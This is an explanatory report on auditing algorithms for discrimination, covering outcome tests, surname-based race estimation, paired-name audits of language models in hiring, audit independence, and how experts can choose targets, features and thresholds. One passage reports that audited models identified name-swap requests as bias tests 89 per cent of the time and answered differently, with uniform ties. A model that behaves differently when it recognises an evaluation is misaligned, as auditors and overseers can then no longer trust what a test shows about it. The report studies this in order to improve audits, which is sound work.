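Auditors often have only each group's average repayment rate, which includes many borrowers who were never close to rejection. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. In group A, 100 borrowers have a 90 per cent chance and 100 have a 60 per cent chance. In group B, 20 have a 90 per cent chance and 180 have a 60 per cent chance. The average repayment rate is 75 per cent in group A and 63 per cent in group B, so the lender appears to have been stricter with group A, although it applied the same threshold to both. *A Simple,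 Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) contains a similar example, in which a single threshold of 50 per cent produces repayment rates of 71 and 64 per cent.

Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. It can also hide discrimination. If applicants in group B have either a 75 or a 60 per cent chance of repaying and the lender rejects those with a 60 per cent chance, its borrowers in both groups repay at 75 per cent. The outcome test then finds no discrimination, although the lender would have accepted the rejected applicants if they had been in group A.

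In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a *threshold test* that jointly estimates each group's risk distribution and the threshold the group faced. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in real data. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), the threshold test requires so much statistical knowledge that many practitioners are discouraged from using it.

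Decision models make discrimination easier to test for in one respect, because they score every applicant. An auditor can compare only the borrowers who barely passed. If 92 per cent of the women in this group repay but only 85 per cent of the men, the model overstates the women's risk relative to the men's. This test requires enough borderline cases and unbiased repayment records.

### When nobody recorded race or sex

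All these tests require the auditor to know each person's group. Many organisations never ask for this information, and applicants may decline to give it. In the data Bommasani and colleagues used, about 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers had no names from which to infer it, so they left these people out, which they expected would make them undercount the affected jobs.

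Auditors who do have names and addresses can estimate group membership. First names usually indicate sex. For race, a common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent. The formula assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

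Errors in these estimates change the measured gap. Suppose a model selects 45 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor's labels are correct for 80 per cent of the people labelled Black and 90 per cent of those labelled white, and the rest belong to the other group. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the auditor will measure selection rates of 48 and 58.5 per cent. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the model appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

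However, the mistakes are often related to the decisions, because the model may use the same addresses that the auditor uses. In the two-postcode town described earlier, the lender approved everyone from the North and nobody from the South, so it approved 80 per cent of majority applicants and 20 per cent of minority applicants. An auditor who labels everyone in the North "majority" and everyone in the South "minority" would report approval rates of 100 per cent for the majority and 0 per cent for the minority.

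Some auditors avoid labels and count each applicant fractionally, so that a person from the North counts as 0.8 of a majority applicant and 0.2 of a minority applicant. In this town, that gives the correct approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent. But if the lender had used ethnicity itself, approving every majority applicant and no minority applicant, the same method would give 68 and 32 per cent, a gap of 36 points when the true gap is 100. The size and direction of the error depend on why the model treats the groups differently, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. It is more reliable to ask a random sample of applicants their ethnicity and check the estimates against their answers.

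### Changing one detail and asking again

An auditor who has no records may still be able to query the model. Auditors usually submit two applications that differ in one attribute and compare the answers. Economists developed this method to test employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. The CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

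An auditor can run the same CV through a model under different names any number of times, whereas an employer would notice the duplicates. The auditor also doesn't need data on outcomes or real applicants.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job postings, creating 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

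For paired data, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both candidates get the same answer. If b pairs favour the white name and c pairs favour the Black name, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. This gives a χ² of about 186 and a gap of 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, similar to the gap among human employers.

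Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. The pattern for sex was similar, as GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points and most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, so there is little evidence about the older generation.

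### Why paired audits disagree

Other audits from 2025 and 2026 found different patterns of bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs and found that it scored women higher but Black men lower, a pattern that a test of sex alone would not reveal. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context, and that interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

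Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They took 2,484 CVs and wrote twelve versions of each, for two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, each told to act first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The versions also differed in their adjectives, with men described by words such as "decisive" and women by words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as regular recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

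A model may favor women when selecting candidates to interview but suggest higher salaries for men. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in the same two models. An employer who uses a model for both tasks needs to audit it on each.

An audit's result also depends on how the auditor sets the task. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for financial aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. When the models had to divide $10,000 among requests, the average racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the name, and $121 if they also described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

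Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and the racial gap in hiring decisions was about 0.2 points, well within the range expected by chance. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race. To check their method, they planted artificial gaps in the data and reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a very small bias.

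Auditors should vary the order in which candidates are presented. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested twelve models that choose between fixed answers and found that swapping two options changed between 0 and 73 per cent of the choices. Auditors should also allow ties. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would be a severe failure of the four-fifths rule, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

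Tests can also be too obvious. When asked afterwards what a request with near-identical applications was for, Vohra and Ravikiran's models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. They also declared a tie whenever the applications differed in only one detail, even a hobby. Such a tie is little evidence of how the models would treat real applicants, who differ in many ways at once.

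Together, the audits do not show that language models generally discriminate against minority applicants or in favour of them. Most of the gaps in yes-or-no decisions are under three percentage points, which is still enough to matter to an employer with 100,000 applicants. The gaps also depend on the model, the task and the wording, so a useful audit tests the exact model, prompt and output that the employer uses.

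### What a swapped name leaves unchanged

A paired test measures the effect of the attribute the auditor changes. The lender in the two-postcode town uses only the postcode, so an auditor who changes an applicant's name or ethnicity will get the same answer. The lender would pass the test even though its approval rates for the two groups are far apart.

CVs also contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides the name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian women did worst. Languages were the main clue to ethnicity, but Chen and Xiao found that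 removing them is not enough. They listed only English on all 620 of their CVs, and nine models still identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time from descriptions of community work and interests.

A model that can infer ethnicity does not necessarily use it to score candidates. In Chen and Xiao's study, suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues report larger consequences, partly because they counted how often each group reached the top score for a job, which can depend on a single point. Both measures are legitimate, but counting top scores is relevant only if employers shortlist just the highest-scoring candidates.

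Auditors can change several clues together, as Keita and colleagues did, but then they have to decide which clues are improper. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the contents of a CV into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and address). Their 60,800 artificial CVs follow US population statistics, so that groups differ in both respects roughly as they do in reality. The method then separates the two effects. Suppose a model gives these average scores:

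| | Name and address typical of group A | Name and address typical of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications typical of group A | 70 | 67 |
| Qualifications typical of group B | 64 | 59 |

The total gap between the groups is 70 − 59 = 11 points. Changing the name and address lowers the result by 3 points with group A's qualifications and 5 points with group B's, an average of 4. Changing the qualifications lowers it by 6 or 8 points, an average of 7. An employer might be able to justify the 7 points from qualifications but not the 4 from name and address. The calculation cannot show whether education is a legitimate factor, which it may not be if, for instance, the job does not need a degree.

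*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that checks individual decisions. The tool replaces a person's values for a list of group-related features with those of the advantaged group, scores the person again, and flags the case if the decision changes. In a test on US census data, reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55 per cent of the people harmed. But the test counted people as harmed if the tool's own substitution changed the decision, so the result is little evidence about bias from features missing from the list. Barach acknowledges that the tool does not detect such features.

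### What reading the code can establish

From the source code, an auditor can see which features go into a model, which target it predicts, where the threshold lies, and whether the vendor's fairness check runs before a model goes into use. The auditor can also see how the modellers prepared the data, for example whether they dropped unusual cases or merged small ethnic groups into one category. At the invented lender, an auditor would see straight away that the target is late payment and that the postcode is a feature.

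Auditors cannot tell from the training code alone how the finished model treats people, because the same program can produce a fair model from one set of records and a biased one from another. The lender's program would look the same whether its clerks had phoned every customer before the deadline or only some. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* therefore recommends that auditors have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and that they check this material for manipulation. With the data and the training program, an auditor can retrain the model without the postcode and see how the decisions change. Researchers from Northeastern University had this kind of access at pymetrics, and also ran its code on artificial data. Reading a large language model's weights is of little help, since nobody can tell from billions of numbers how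 the model will judge a CV.

### Who carries out the audit

An organisation's own staff have the best access to its model but are the least independent auditors. Brookings cites Amazon, which found that its CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. A journalist revealed this some years later.

Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee an independent audit. HireVue, which sells hiring software, paid the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one of its assessments. ORCAA read the documentation and spoke to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse the data or test the model. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Brookings recommends that auditors be paid before delivering the results, have no other financial relationship with the company,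 and keep the right to publish. Financial auditors work under common standards, legal liability and government oversight, but Brookings found that auditors of algorithms had almost none of these.

Journalists and academics are freer to publish, but they usually have to arrange their own access, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Members of the public can also help decide which cases of bias deserve attention. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to compare cases of bias in AI agents, and the participants prioritized high-stakes situations and cases where every agent from a group made the same choice. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed.

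Many organisations now rent their models from a provider, which can change them without asking. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test about a year later. Of the four original models, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth had kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals.

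The invented lender has several kinds of bias, and no single method would reveal them all.

| Problem at the lender | Decision records | Paired queries | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is late payment, not failure to repay | Visible if the records include final repayment | Not visible | The target is visible, the harm is not |
| Clerks reminded only some borrowers | The gap in approvals is visible, its cause is not | Not visible | Not visible |
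| Postcode stands in for ethnicity | The gap in approvals is visible | Visible only if the auditor changes the postcode | The use of postcode is visible |
| The threshold is needlessly strict | Visible from borrowers who barely passed | Not visible | The threshold is visible, its effect is not |
| Officers overrule the model for some applicants | Visible if the records include both the recommendation and the decision | Not visible | Not visible |

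Applicant records leave out people who never applied. If a job advertisement reaches mostly men, the employer has no record of the women who did not see it. Researchers testing Meta's ad delivery for this problem therefore had to buy advertisements and count who saw them.

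## What can domain experts decide while a model is being built?

Many of the faults an audit finds come from choices the modeller made early, often without asking anyone who knew the field. The loan officer at the invented lender knows about seasonal workers, but that knowledge helps applicants only if the modeller builds it into the model, for example by changing the target, dropping a feature, constraining the scores or moving the threshold.

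### The target of the health-risk score

Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use a commercial risk score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

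The features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The score predicted this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, costs in that following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

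However, the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination by doctors and mistrust of them. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost, the model's own target, would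 have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
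|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected group accounts for less of the total spending. Whether that is a loss depends on what the programme is for, which a clinician or manager can judge better than a modeller. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care.

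Changing the target raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Secondary accounts, such as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, often give the rise as 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but those figures come from a simulation that kept the original scores. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the bias was, but a hospital could not use it to select patients in advance, because it relies on each patient's race and their illnesses during the year that the score is supposed to predict.

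Another well-known figure, an 84 per cent reduction in bias, comes from a separate test on the manufacturer's national data. Among 3.7 million insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758.

All these results come from past records. The manufacturer, Optum, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other information to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). Obermeyer told the US Senate in written testimony that many of the biased algorithms remained in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He added that it was unclear whether the company was selling the rebuilt score or the original, according to the hearing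 record (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). No published study appears to have measured who received extra care after the rebuild.

### When the better target is also flawed, or disputed

A count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, which are more common among patients with poor access to care.

The same difficulty affects rules that experts write by hand. By January 2027, US states must require many adults to work or do a similar activity to qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. People who are "medically frail" are exempt, and states identify them largely from insurance claims. Florida recognises five groups of diagnoses and requires a doctor's certificate and two impairments in daily activities. California recognises 13 and requires only one impairment and no certificate. Basu and Berkowitz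 (2026), in *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, simulated the rules of 17 states using survey data on 75,043 Medicaid recipients. Florida's rule identified 14 per cent of disabled adults and California's identified 44 per cent.

Basu and Berkowitz then tested a broader rule that covered 13 families of diagnoses, required one impairment and no certificate, and was combined with better data sharing. On average, it found 46 per cent of disabled adults instead of 31 per cent. The gap between white adults and American Indians and Alaska Natives fell from 11.6 to 6.3 percentage points, but the gap between white and Black adults fell only from 12.8 to 11.5. A broader definition does little for people whose illnesses are never recorded. The size of the remaining gap also partly reflects the simulation's assumptions, including that claims data identify 72 per cent of eligible white adults but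 only 58 per cent of eligible Black adults.

If experts disagree about the target, a modeller can train a model on each version and compare the people selected. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a hiring simulator that does this. The user creates two definitions of a good employee by choosing how much memory, reasoning, attention and two other mental traits matter in each. The simulator applies each definition to real cognitive test data to label people as good employees or not, then trains a model on each set of labels. The two models often select very different shares of men and women, or of people from different countries. Because the labels are artificial, the simulator cannot show which definition would find better workers. For real hiring, Gala and colleagues suggest asking several managers which employees they consider good, or combining measures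 such as sales and time to promotion. Managers' ratings may be biased, so those labels also need checking.

Comparing targets doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a measure that identified the least biased of the three health targets using the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available.

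### Reviewing the features

For each feature, experts can judge whether there is a good reason for it to predict the target, whether staff record it equally well for every group, and whether it mainly carries information about group membership.

Domain experts sometimes keep a feature but redefine it. The US system for allocating kidney transplants used to count a patient's waiting time from the day they joined the national list. Minority patients had often spent longer on dialysis before joining, so since 2014 the system has counted from the first regular dialysis if that came earlier. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that the gap between Black and white patients' listing rates then narrowed. But rates fell for all groups, so the narrower gap does not mean that more Black patients joined the list.

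A model may have too many features for experts to discuss them all. Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, propose a way to find the ones worth discussing. They swap the values of one feature, leave the others unchanged, and measure how far the model's predictions shift. They then swap the feature together with those it influences, to capture its indirect effects as well. They also measure how much the model relies on each feature. The modeller can remove a feature that introduces bias but contributes little to the predictions. If the feature contributes a lot, Openja and colleagues want domain experts to decide whether the bias is acceptable in that setting.

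Experts are especially useful when the target is a proxy, because adding a feature can then improve the model's test results while making it worse at its real task. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this for models that predict arrests in order to estimate crime. Suppose two men each have two past arrests for minor drug offences but live in areas with different levels of policing. People in both areas commit 20 such offences on average, and the number each man commits in future will be halfway between his own past number and that average.

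| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Offences that lead to an arrest | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Past offences | 10 | 40 |
| Expected future offences | 15 | 30 |
| Expected future arrests | 3 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the area as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the man in the heavily policed area. A judge who reads this prediction as the risk of crime will rank the two men in the wrong order. Without the area, the model gives both men the same score, which is still wrong but less so.

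Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Y be what one wants to know, Y′ the recorded target, Z the feature in question and X all the other features. If the model is linear in Z, then leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

have opposite signs. In words, among people who are alike in all other respects, the feature goes with more of the recorded target but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving the feature out also helps if its link with the true outcome is zero. If the target differs from the truth only by random noise, more information is generally better.

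The modeller can calculate the link with the recorded target from the data, but the link with the true outcome is a judgement about how police work and who commits crimes, because nobody has a full record of offences. When the researchers applied the rule to 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they had to simulate the offences under a range of assumptions, and the better choice depended on the assumption. An expert who wrongly believes that crime is equal in both areas will discard useful information. The usual test set cannot show which choice is better, because it records arrests and will favour the model that uses the area.

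### Should the model know a person's race or sex?

As the COMPAS scores showed, a model that ignores sex can overstate women's risk relative to men's. A similar argument applies to race. If police arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, three past arrests are weaker evidence of danger when the defendant is Black, and a model that ignores race will overestimate his risk.

A common objection is that it is wrong to judge someone by what other members of their group have done, whatever the result. In medicine, critics add that using race, as some kidney-function equations did, can suggest that race is a biological category. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* accepts race in an algorithm only to account for conditions such as structural racism.

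Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2020), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested how firmly people hold the objection. They asked a representative sample of US adults to choose between two tools for deciding which defendants to release before trial. One tool ignored race, or sex for some participants, and the other used it. Without further information, 90 per cent preferred the race-blind tool and 65 per cent the gender-blind one. Other participants first read a short argument that a blind tool overestimates the risk of Black or female defendants. On a scale from −3 (strong preference for the blind tool) to 3 (strong preference for the other tool), their average answer was close to zero. The argument had similar effects on 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

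Another group saw how many defendants each tool would release. Support for using race or sex rose with the share of Black or female defendants released. Participants given no information about race answered almost exactly like those told that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people want blind models because they expect such models to help disadvantaged groups, and that they change their minds if they learn otherwise.

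The experiment is weaker evidence about what people would accept after hearing both sides. The passage presented one side and said that the blind tool "discriminates", and participants never learned how the tools would affect public safety. An average near zero can also mean that people were divided. When participants had to choose whether a reason about outcomes or one about classifying people was closer to their own, only about 30 per cent chose the one about outcomes. In a survey by Harrison and colleagues that the paper cites, people generally preferred blind models even when these led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail.

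Nyarko and colleagues suggest training the model with and without the protected characteristic, and including the characteristic only if doing so benefits the protected group. An expert panel could compare the two models' decisions this way before it votes. US law is unclear on whether a public body may then choose the race-aware model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using gender to make a risk tool more accurate did not violate due process, but it did not rule on equal protection.

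### Monotonic constraints

Experts often know in which direction a feature should work, even if they don't know how strongly. A *monotonic constraint* builds this knowledge into the model. If two applicants differ in only one feature, the applicant with the better record may never receive the worse score. For a risk score f, a feature x that should reduce risk, and all other features z, the constraint is

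f(x′, z) ≤ f(x, z) whenever x′ > x.

Suppose the invented lender scores applicants only by their years in their current job and refuses anyone above 15 per cent.

| Years in job | Past borrowers | Recorded late | Score without constraint | Score with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 to 5 | 300 | 36 | 12% | 13% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 16 | 16% | 13% |
| Over 10 | 400 | 32 | 8% | 8% |

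Without the constraint, the lender approves someone with three years in the job and refuses someone with seven. The reversal could easily be due to chance, because the 6-to-10-year group has only 100 borrowers. A standard way to enforce the constraint is to merge the two groups that are in the wrong order, which gives 52 late payers among 400 borrowers, or 13 per cent. The lender now approves both applicants. Chance reversals like this are most likely when data are scarce, so the constraint can be particularly useful for small minority groups.

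The constraint does harm if the experts are wrong about the direction. For example, if many borrowers with six to ten years in the job work at a factory that is about to close, their higher risk is real and the constraint hides it. In Obermeyer and colleagues' health care data, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients but fewer outpatient visits. Forcing a score of medical need to rise with outpatient visits may seem obviously right, but it could penalise people with poor access to care.

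When experts disagree about a direction, the modeller can fit the model with each direction and look at the cases where the scores differ. If there are too few cases to tell who is right, the choice remains a matter of judgement. A monotonic constraint only restricts how the model uses the features it covers. The lender could apply one to income and still refuse everyone from the South of the two-postcode town.

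### Marking the acceptable paths

Experts can draw a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first influences the second. They then follow each path from group membership to the score and mark it as acceptable or not.

Suppose the lender's model calculates risk, in per cent, as

20 − 0.2 × income + 10 × seasonal,

where income is in thousands of dollars and "seasonal" is 1 for seasonal workers and 0 for everyone else. Majority applicants earn 30 on average and 10 per cent of them are seasonal workers, so their average score is 20 − 6 + 1 = 15. Minority applicants earn 25 and 40 per cent are seasonal workers, which gives 20 − 5 + 4 = 19. Of the four-point gap, one point runs through income and three through seasonal work.

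The loan officer accepts the path through income, because people repay loans from their income, but rejects the one through seasonal work, because seasonal workers eventually repay. The modeller then gives everyone the same value for the seasonal term, which shrinks the gap to one point.

This result depends on the diagram being complete. If seasonal work also lowers income, and accounts for $3,000 of the $5,000 income gap between the groups, then it still accounts for 0.6 of the remaining 1 point. The loan officer has to judge this path too, and she can do so only if the diagram has an arrow from seasonal work to income.

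Experts may also agree on the arrows but disagree about which paths are acceptable. If minority applicants earn less because employers discriminate against them, some will say the lender should not pass on this disadvantage. Others will reply that a low income makes a loan harder to repay, whatever its cause. The diagram cannot resolve this, but it shows that the dispute concerns one point of the gap. The modeller can build both versions and report how many decisions differ between them.

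Openja and colleagues, citing the causal theorist Judea Pearl, warn against mistaking a *mediator* for a *confounder*. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so an analyst should adjust for it. A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome, and adjusting for it hides the part of the effect that passes through it. In the two-postcode town, an analyst who adjusts for postcode as if it were a confounder will miss the whole gap between the groups.

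### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Domain experts can also say how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $500 on one that the borrower does not. At a default risk of p, lending pays if (1 − p) × 100 is greater than p × 500, so p must be below 100/600, or about 17 per cent. In general, if a false alarm costs F and a missed case costs M, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

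t = F / (F + M).

Here a false alarm means refusing someone who would have repaid, and a missed case means lending to someone who defaults. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities of the outcome that causes the loss. The lender's model predicts late payment, so the lender cannot use its scores in the formula until it changes the model's target to default.

The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. If applicants who are wrongly refused pay an extra $25 to borrow elsewhere, F rises to $125 and the threshold to 20 per cent. If each default also costs the borrower $125 in fees, M rises to $625 and the threshold returns to 17 per cent. The lender's accountant can supply the original figures but probably not the borrowers' costs, which a debt adviser might know.

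Experts may disagree widely about how serious each kind of error is. If three clinicians think that missing a sick patient is 4, 9 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, their answers imply referral thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent. Averaging the thresholds gives 11.7 per cent, while averaging the ratios first gives 8.6 per cent. The median is 10 per cent either way. Before choosing, the hospital should count the patients with scores between 5 and 20 per cent. The disagreement hardly matters if there are few, but if there are many and most belong to one group, the choice of threshold will largely determine how that group fares.

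Sometimes capacity sets the threshold, as when a programme has places for only 3 per cent of patients. The formula can then be used in reverse, to work out how much worse the threshold treats a missed crisis than a wasted place. If the last patient admitted has a 40 per cent risk of a medical crisis, the hospital is acting as though a missed crisis were only 1.5 times as bad as a wasted place. Clinicians who find that ratio absurd can use it to argue for a larger programme.

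## Does involving experts make models less biased?

The loan officer who knows about seasonal workers can make the hypothetical lender's decisions less biased only if someone asks her, the modeller acts on her answer, and the new model changes what happens to applicants. The modeller might listen to her but keep late payment as the target because those data are already available. Or he might change the target to unpaid debt, but officers might still ask minority applicants for extra documents. An organisation can easily show that it consulted experts, but it is harder to show that this changed its model, and harder still to show that people then received less biased decisions.

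### Who makes the choices in practice

For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. Developers made most of the choices that affect fairness, often without guidance from anyone who knew the field. One developer said the team discussed performance measures with the municipality, but two team members made the final selection. A manager relied on technical staff to judge error rates and bias, and called the question of when a model is good enough "a bit of a grey area".

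An adviser on a fraud model asked whether, when the records confirm a flag, the person committed fraud or was unable to fill in the forms properly. A caseworker could have helped to answer that question. A model trained on a label that mixes the two cases may learn to flag people who struggle with paperwork.

Citizens had even less influence than domain experts. One interviewee recalled citizens rejecting a municipality's model, which the interviewee attributed to a general dislike of technology. But rejecting a model is also a form of feedback, and an organisation can consult people without accepting what they say. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with a pilot of its welfare model despite objections from its council of welfare recipients.

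The interviewees were developers, managers and advisers, and none was a caseworker or welfare recipient. Dankloff and colleagues also counted how often the interviewees mentioned each role, finding 189 mentions of developers and 22 of the people affected. These counts are only a rough guide to who had influence.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked 11 industry practitioners to build a model that would help Portuguese secondary schools decide which pupils need tutoring, and watched them work. The participants then tried two fairness toolkits, free software packages that measure disparities and apply corrections. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them deleted or ignored sensitive features without checking whether other features might act as proxies.

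The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A teacher might have objected that predicting only pass or fail hides the difference between a pupil just below the pass mark and one far behind.

Several participants said they wanted to talk to education or legal experts before going further. In a survey by the same researchers, 20 of the 27 people who answered the question said they would consult experts in the business domain about a fairness problem. But only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

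### Better data or better advice?

The largest experiment on how people build biased models involved engineers but no domain experts. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) recruited about 400 engineers, roughly 80 per cent of them students at a university machine-learning bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test results from the kind of details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose actual results the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions. To test directly for discrimination, the researchers included candidates who were identical except for gender.

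They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting a biased sample |

According to the trial registration of *Biased Programmers?*, the biased sample consisted of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths.

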